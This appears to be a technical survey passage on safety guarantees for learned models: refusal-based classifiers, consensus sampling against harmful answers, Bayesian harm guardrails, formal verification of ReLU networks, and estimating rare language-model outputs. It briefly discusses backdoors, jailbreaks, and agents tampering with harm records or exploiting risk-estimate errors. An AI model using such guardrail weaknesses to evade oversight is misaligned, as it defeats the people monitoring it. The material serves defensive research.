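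Even with a small class, a developer may have to accept many refusals on new data. The refusal rate on new inputs is at most the rate on ordinary inputs plus the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the share of inputs that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. If 30% of new inputs are of a kind that never occurred in training and the rest are ordinary, a 2% refusal rate on ordinary inputs gives an upper bound of 32% on new ones.

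The algorithm also needs the test inputs before it decides what to refuse. Otherwise, an attacker who finds one mistake can repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues simulated this attack on handwritten letters by filling half of the test set with nearly identical copies of one misclassified image per letter. SelectiveNet, which uses only the training data to decide what to refuse, refused 24% of the test images and was wrong on 77% of those it answered. A simple classifier that recognised and refused the suspicious images made few errors and refused few ordinary letters.

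The right answers must also come from the chosen class. In the two-weight network, the same rule would refuse to answer at (1, 1) but answer 6 at (3, 0), even if the right output there were 7. The guarantee weakens quickly when the class is only approximately right. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the class's best function has an error of η on both old and new data, no method can guarantee that errors and refusals are both below √(η/8), which is 5% when η = 2%.

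Later work extends the approach. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gets its classifier by fitting polynomials to the training data, so it doesn't need Rejectron's assumption that some procedure can always find the function with the fewest errors. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies refusal to systems that learn by imitating demonstrated actions.

### Answers that several language models could have given

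Language models choose among a huge number of possible answers, so two models rarely write the same one. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, compare the probabilities that k models give to an answer instead. Their algorithm picks a model at random, draws an answer from it, and accepts the answer with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities)/(average of all k probabilities).

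If it has accepted nothing after R attempts, it refuses to answer.

Suppose three models give a harmful answer probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.3, and s = 2. The average of the two smallest is 0.0015 and the average of all three is 0.101, so the algorithm accepts this answer about 1.5% of the times it comes up. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any request, the algorithm's probability of giving a harmful answer is at most R times the average for the s safest models. If two of the three models each have a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to that request, R = 10 limits the risk to one in 100,000, whatever the third model does. The developer doesn't need to know which models are safe or how to recognise a harmful answer.

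The algorithm can meet this guarantee and still refuse often. It refuses with probability (1 − Z)^R, where R is the number of attempts. To calculate Z, take the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models give each possible answer, then sum these averages over all answers. With ten attempts, the algorithm refuses 11% of the time if Z is 0.2 and 99% of the time if Z is 0.001. Kalai and colleagues call it a crucial limitation that even harmless language models may overlap very little.

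They also expect the method to work better against a backdoor planted in one model than against jailbreaks, which often work on many models. In the refusal study by Chang and colleagues, even models with different pretraining data failed on many of the same requests, which supports this concern. Like an ensemble of reward models, the algorithm can't remove an error that all its models share.

### The worst plausible hypothesis

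When several explanations fit the data, a developer can still avoid actions that at least one plausible explanation predicts to be dangerous. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops a guardrail of this kind. It gives each theory in a set of theories about the world a prior weight, which is how plausible the theory is before any data arrive. Theories that predict the data well gain weight, and the others lose it.

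Suppose three theories have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 after training, and give an action harm probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.9. The weighted average is

0.7·0.001 + 0.2·0.01 + 0.1·0.9 = 0.0927,

and the maximum is 0.9. If the guardrail blocks actions with a harm probability above 0.1, the average lets this action through and the maximum blocks it.

With many theories, almost anything will be harmful according to some far-fetched theory, so the guardrail must drop the least plausible ones. If it drops theories with a weight below 0.15, the maximum probability of harm in the example falls to 0.01. But if the dropped theory is true, the real probability of harm is 90 times that bound.

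Bengio and colleagues use a slightly different cut-off. They rank the theories by weight and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. In the example, these ratios are 1, 0.22 and 0.1, so α = 0.15 again drops the last theory. They prove that the maximum over the remaining theories is a valid bound at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

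α < δ·(prior weight of the true theory).

This is because the true theory seldom loses much of its weight. The reciprocal of its weight doesn't rise on average as data arrive, so the chance that it ever rises twentyfold is at most 1 in 20. With δ = 0.05 and a prior weight of 0.1, the true theory keeps a weight of at least 0.005 with 95% probability, and any α below 0.005 retains it. The convenient cut-off of 0.15 has no such support, because even if each of the three theories started with a weight of one third, δ would have to be above 0.45, which leaves less than 55% confidence in the bound.

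For networks, the prior weight of the true theory could be extremely small. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the local volume of a small language model at one in 10^360,000,000. If the prior weight were that small, α would have to be even smaller, and the guardrail would keep nearly every theory that fits the data.

More data may not help either. Bengio and colleagues prove that with independent examples from a fixed source, the true theory eventually outweighs all others, but this requires any two theories to predict the data differently. In the two-weight network, w2 = 0 and w2 = 100 give the same predictions whenever x2 is zero, so no amount of such data changes their relative probability from its prior value. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar case with one theory about when harm occurs and another about when someone records it. The data can't distinguish the two theories as long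 as the records are accurate, although an agent that tampers with the records would make their predictions differ.

They tested the guardrail in a simulated game with ten possible actions and 1,024 possible reward rules, one of which was true. Any reward above a threshold caused an explosion. With a small α, the guardrail prevented most explosions by blocking almost every action. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions, and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed much like the weighted average. For a 95% guarantee with equal prior weights, α would have to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

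Large networks would also make the calculation difficult. Bengio and colleagues list several open problems, including estimating the weights, finding the most cautious plausible theory quickly, and stopping an agent from exploiting errors in the estimated risk.

### What the data cannot justify

None of these bounds is informative over the whole minimum-loss set, because networks in the set can give any output where training doesn't determine it. Each method gets a useful bound by restricting the set, but we can't confirm from the training data that the restriction is right.

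Suppose an output above 10 at (1, 1) would be dangerous. The output is 2 + w2, so if w2 is between −5 and 5, the output can't exceed 7, and the action seems safe. If w2 can be as high as 9, the output can reach 11. Every value of w2 in either range fits the two training examples perfectly. Using probabilities still requires an assumption about w2, because the result depends on the prior. If the prior for w2 is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the probability of a dangerous output is less than one in 10^15. With a standard deviation of 10, it is 21%.

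In most of these methods, the restriction is an assumption about the right answers or the true state of the world, not about the network in use. A developer can run that network at (1, 1) and read off its output, but doesn't know which member of the minimum-loss set, if any, gives the right output there. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the right answers differ from the classifier's no more than a simple critic's do, and Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the right answers come from a class of limited size. Both assumptions could be reasonable for a familiar kind of change, such as photographs from a new hospital, and wrong for inputs that an attacker invents.

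New data can replace part of the assumption. One accurate measurement at (1, 1) fixes w2 and reduces the line of exact fits to a single network. A search for disagreement helps a developer choose that measurement. Lee and colleagues use disagreement this way when they label the inputs on which their heads differ most. The measurement also determines the right answers on other inputs, but only if those answers follow the form w1·x1 + w2·x2, which two or three examples can't establish.

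## Computing the worst output of a single network

A developer can run a finished network on any input, but not on every input. Formal verification replaces the missing runs with a proof. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the task as follows: given a network Φ, a set X of inputs and a set S of unsafe outputs, show that

Φ(x) is not in S, for every x in X.

A verifier, like the one that Le and Cao ran on digit classifiers, can prove the statement, find a counterexample in X, or run out of time. A proof holds for every input in X and needs no assumption about how training selected the network.

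The calculation is easy if the network is linear. Suppose training left the two-weight network at w1 = 2 and w2 = 100, and x1 and x2 can each be anything from 0 to 1. The output 2·x1 + 100·x2 is then largest at (1, 1), where it is 102. Hidden units make the problem harder because each can be on or off.

### ReLU units as yes-or-no variables

Let z be the input to a ReLU unit and y its output, and suppose that z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Then y = ReLU(z) if and only if the following constraints hold for b = 0 or b = 1:

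y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·b, y ≤ z − l·(1 − b).

With b = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. With b = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. A unit whose input can't change sign over X doesn't need a binary variable.

Writing every unit this way turns the search for the largest output into a mixed-integer linear program, in which all constraints are linear but some variables must be 0 or 1. Once every b has a value, standard software solves the rest quickly. But a network with 150 units has 2^150 combinations, or about 1.4·10^45. Solvers skip most of these by branch and bound. They fix one variable at a time, calculate an upper limit on the output in each branch, and drop a branch if its limit is below an output they have already found. In bad cases they can drop only a few branches, and each extra unit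 can double the work.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verification is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every network would also quickly solve many problems known to be difficult. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. An example of a clause is "a or not b or c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. A network that outputs 1 minus the sum of such units reaches 1 only if every clause holds. Two more units per variable can detect values between 0 and 1, so a verifier can exclude them.

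In practice, verifiers can still solve many such problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the competing verifiers solved all 100 networks in a set encoding 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables.

### Cheaper bounds and their slack

Verifiers save time by calculating limits on the output without settling which units are on. Take the bump from an earlier section with H = 2,

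2·[ReLU(x − 3) − 2·ReLU(x − 3.5) + ReLU(x − 4)],

for x between 3 and 4. Its true range is from 0 to 1, with the peak at x = 3.5.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, works out a range for each unit separately. The first unit lies between 0 and 1, the second between 0 and 0.5, and the third is 0. The output therefore lies between 2·(0 − 1) = −2 and 2·(1 − 0) = 2. These limits are valid but loose, because the method combines values that never occur together. The upper limit assumes that the first unit is 1 while the second is 0, but the first unit reaches 1 only at x = 4, where the second is 0.5.

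A better method keeps track of how each unit depends on x. Let z = x − 3.5, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and let y = ReLU(z) be the second unit. The output is then 2z + 1 − 4y. Over this range, y is never above the line 0.5·z + 0.25 and never below the line α·z, for any α between 0 and 1. The upper line shows that the output is at least 0. The lower line shows that it is at most

1 + (2 − 4α)·z, which is never more than 1 + |1 − 2α|.

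This upper limit is 2 when α is 0 or 1, but α = 0.5 gives the exact value, 1. The winning verifier of the 2026 competition uses the CROWN family of methods, which uses lines of this kind at every layer. The α-CROWN version searches for the best slopes by gradient descent.

In deeper networks, even the best slopes usually leave some slack. The slack can't make a proof wrong, but it can keep the verifier from proving a true statement. For example, interval arithmetic can't show that the bump never exceeds 1.5. The verifier can then split the problem by whether a unit is on or off and calculate tighter limits for each case.

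Verification can therefore find failures that testing misses. In the earlier example, 61% of tests that each sampled 1,000 random points missed a bump 0.001 wide with a peak of 1,000. A verifier finds the peak after at most a few splits, because it treats each linear piece as a whole, however narrow.

### Certified worst cases in power grids

Power grid operators must repeatedly decide how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading a generator or a line. A trained neural network can approximate the answer much faster than a conventional solver. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) calculated how far such networks can exceed the generator and line limits, using a simplified, linear model of the grid and networks with three hidden layers of 50 ReLU units.

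Their simulated grids had between 9 and 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. For each grid, they solved 100,000 random cases and used 80,000 for training. On the other 20,000, the average error was below 1% of a generator's range. They then compared the worst violation among all 100,000 cases with the worst violation over every permitted demand. The table gives results in megawatts for four of the seven grids, averaged over five networks per grid.

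| Buses | Generator limits, worst sample | Generator limits, certified worst | Line limits, worst sample | Line limits, certified worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 57 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

Across the seven grids, the certified worst violation was on average 6.7 times the worst violation in the samples. For the line limits of the 118-bus grid, it was 32.7 times as large. For the 57-bus grid, the calculation showed that no permitted demand leads to an overloaded line.

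In this task, equations define the right answer for every demand, so Venzke and colleagues could also calculate the network's largest possible error. In the 118-bus grid, a generator's setting could be wrong by up to 265.7% of its permitted range, compared with 35.0% in the samples. For the two largest grids, the solver did not finish this calculation within three hours.

One of their shortcuts weakens the guarantee. If a unit was on in every sample or off in every sample, they fixed it in that state, which removed the yes-or-no variables of more than half the units. But a unit that stayed off in 100,000 samples may switch on at some other permitted demand. The calculation then excludes that demand, so the true worst case could be larger than the certified one. A sound version would fix a unit only after proving that its input can't change sign.

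The worst cases lay at the edges of the permitted range. When Venzke and colleagues restricted each load to between 68% and 92% of its maximum, the certified values for three grids fell below a fifth of their original size. Random sampling probably missed the worst cases because random samples rarely combine many extreme loads. The chance that ten particular loads all fall in the top tenth of their ranges is one in ten billion.

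Venzke and colleagues conclude that developers should train a network on a wider range of demands than it will face in use. Their evidence is indirect, because they examined the same networks on narrower ranges rather than training new ones on wider ranges.

### Worst-case bounds in the training objective

A mixed-integer program takes too long to solve at every training step. CROWN's bounds are faster to calculate and change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can reduce them. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty to the training loss that averages CROWN's upper bounds on how far each generator, line and bus can exceed its permitted range. These bounds hold for every permitted demand, including those outside the training data.

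They used a more realistic, nonlinear model of the grid and trained each network with and without the penalty. They then searched for the smallest violation limit that a verifier could prove, by repeatedly halving the interval of possible values. The table shows results for networks that output generator settings. The cost score measures how closely the cost of the network's solutions matches that of a conventional solver's, with 100% for a perfect match. The voltage columns give the proven limit on how far a generator's voltage can go outside its permitted range, as a multiple of the nominal voltage.

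| Buses | Cost score, ordinary | Cost score, with penalty | Voltage limit, ordinary | Voltage limit, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 97.3% | 97.3% | 1.09 | 0.02 |
| 118 | 96.9% | 96.9% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 300 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 2.33 | 0.10 |
| 793 | 98.9% | 98.9% | 2.83 | 0.09 |

In the 5,000 test cases for each grid, neither version exceeded a voltage limit by more than 0.02. The test cases therefore showed almost no difference between networks whose proven limits differed by a factor of 20 or more.

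A second type of network outputs the voltage at every bus, and formulas then calculate all other quantities from those voltages. For the 793-bus grid, the penalty lowered the proven voltage limit from 53.0 to 0.35. It also made training take 1.42 times as long, and the network matched individual power demands less closely (84.9% instead of 89.5%).

Operators can enforce some limits without a verifier. For example, they can clip a generator's setting to its permitted range before using it, so the setting stays within that range whatever the network outputs. Giraud and colleagues point out that operators can't do this for line flows or for voltages across the grid, because physics determines these.

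### Different proofs and different worst cases

The table compares upper limits, and the verifier was limited to 100 to 300 seconds for each, so the table doesn't show that equally accurate networks have very different worst cases. The worst voltage violation of the ordinary 57-bus network could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 1.09. Giraud and colleagues attribute the largest values they report mainly to loose bounds and too little computing time. The penalty lowers the calculated limit, and it can do this by making a network easier to analyse as well as by making it safer.

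Proving that the ordinary network is worse would require an input at which it breaks a limit by more than the other network ever can. Giraud and colleagues report no violation that large from their test cases. Venzke and colleagues come closer to exact worst cases, but they average over five networks per grid, so their results don't show how much the five differ.

The same problem arises with image classifiers. Ladner and colleagues describe two networks trained to be provably robust to small changes in every pixel. The narrower network classifies 83.5% of ordinary images correctly, and a verifier proved it both correct and robust on 66.0%. For the wider network, these figures are 85.4% and 60.3%. But the verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of images for the narrower network and 14.3% for the wider one. The true share of images on which each network is both correct and robust is therefore between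 66.0% and 72.6% for the narrower network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one, so either could be more robust.

These results show that even a network's worst error in 100,000 samples can be a poor guide to its worst case. Developers can also sometimes prove much more about one network than about another of similar accuracy, as with Le and Cao's digit classifiers. Someone who needs a guarantee has good reason to prefer the first network, even though the second might be just as safe.

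### What one proof covers

A proof covers only the specified inputs and the specified property. In the grid study, it does not apply if even one load rises to 105% of its maximum. A proof that no line overloads doesn't limit the cost of the network's solution. It also assumes a fixed grid layout, so it no longer applies if a line goes out of service.

A proof about one network does not carry over to others, even ones with the same training loss. Suppose a developer proves that the two-weight network with w2 = 0.5 never outputs more than 2.5 for inputs between 0 and 1. Retraining with another seed could leave w2 at 100, making the largest output 102. The developer must therefore run the verifier again after any retraining or fine-tuning. NNV, one of the competing verifiers, can also analyse small changes to the weights. This could extend a proof to nearby networks, but not to the two-weight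 network's whole minimum-loss set, which is an infinite line.

A proof's reliability also depends on the software that produced it. In the 2026 competition, the fourth-place verifier gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, and the winner gave one. Many methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run a network. Ladner and colleagues therefore hope that verifiers will eventually have to produce proofs that others can check.

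### The size of network that verifiers can handle

Interest in these competitions is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams, and Ladner and colleagues list 13 verifiers a year later. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 statements in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came a close second. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

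The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner proved all 18 statements about it, with an average time limit of 20 minutes per statement. Each statement concerned small changes to one photograph, affecting anywhere from a single pixel to the whole image.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. Five verifiers solved every problem in a benchmark whose networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. The best verifier solved only 80% of the problems for image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and 99% of those for power-grid networks with at most 680,000. The competition's vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, have only about 70,000 parameters. They are deliberately small and use a simpler operation in place of layer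 normalisation.

Another benchmark covers two text safety tasks, recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine and recognising medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which a network with 128 hidden units then classifies. For each sentence, the benchmark's developers generated rewordings and drew the smallest box containing the rewordings' numbers. The leading verifiers proved that the classifier gives the right answer throughout 418 of 1,080 boxes, and found errors in the other 662. The proofs don't cover the language model that produces the numbers, so a new rewording could fall outside its box. A point where the classifier fails may also not correspond to any sentence.

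### Proofs about language models

The number of possible inputs to a language model grows exponentially with input length. With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, there are about 5·10^93 possible inputs of 20 tokens. As *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out, a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every one. The paper argues that verification is practical only for sets of inputs with exploitable structure, such as those that follow a formal grammar. According to the paper, Lipschitz bounds are also unsuitable, because they become too pessimistic over many layers and prevent the sharp changes in attention that language models need.

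*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculates guaranteed limits on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens, in the first two of the 12 layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The limits hold for small changes around particular inputs, and they don't apply to the text that the model generates.

A proof about harmful answers would also need an exact definition of harm. One option is to define an answer as harmful if another language model classifies it as harmful. The proof would then be about that model's classifications, including any that are wrong.

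### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

When a proof isn't feasible, a developer can try to estimate how often a bad output occurs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study a simple version of this problem, estimating how often a model's top choice for the next token is a particular target token when the inputs are random. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as English words or pieces of computer code in random order.

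To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. They then selected target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. If a token has a probability of one in ten million, there is a 99.3% chance that none of 65,536 random inputs would produce it.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then weights each sample to correct for the change. Suppose the target appears exactly when the last two input tokens are both "x", and each is independently "x" with probability 0.001, so the true probability is one in a million. If we instead draw inputs in which each of these tokens is "x" half the time, a quarter of them produce the target. We weight each of these by (0.001/0.5)² = 0.000004, which gives an estimate of 0.25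 × 0.000004, or one in a million. Wu and Hilton use the model's gradients to find which tokens to make more common.

This method fails if the search finds no input that produces the target. An alternative, quadratic logit decomposition, doesn't need such an input. It records the model's internal values just before the output and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target. The resulting estimate can be wrong because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

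Both approaches did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. But many of the estimates were zero, which the scoring rule could not handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer would not have those probabilities. On the same test, they found that quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate, while importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, which is the more dangerous error for safety.

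Parulekar and Liu propose a scoring rule that can handle zeros and a method that estimates the rare event's probability in stages. If a tenth of the internal states pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on for six thresholds, the probability is one in a million. At each stage, the method generates new states similar to those that passed. The method was more accurate than quadratic logit decomposition for the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because its errors were usually overestimates.

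Other recent work is closer to real use. According to Parulekar and Liu, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the risk of a harmful answer to a fixed request, drawing complete answers from a version of the model that they have steered towards harmful ones.

All these methods estimate a probability without guaranteeing an upper bound on it. Like the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, the estimates hold only for the chosen distribution of inputs. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution so wide that every input the model might receive has some probability. If each of these inputs had a probability of at least ε, and the true probability of a bad output were below ε, none of them could produce a bad output. But for inputs of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 48,262, ε can be at most about 2·10^(−94), and researchers have tested these methods only on probabilities down to 10^(−9).
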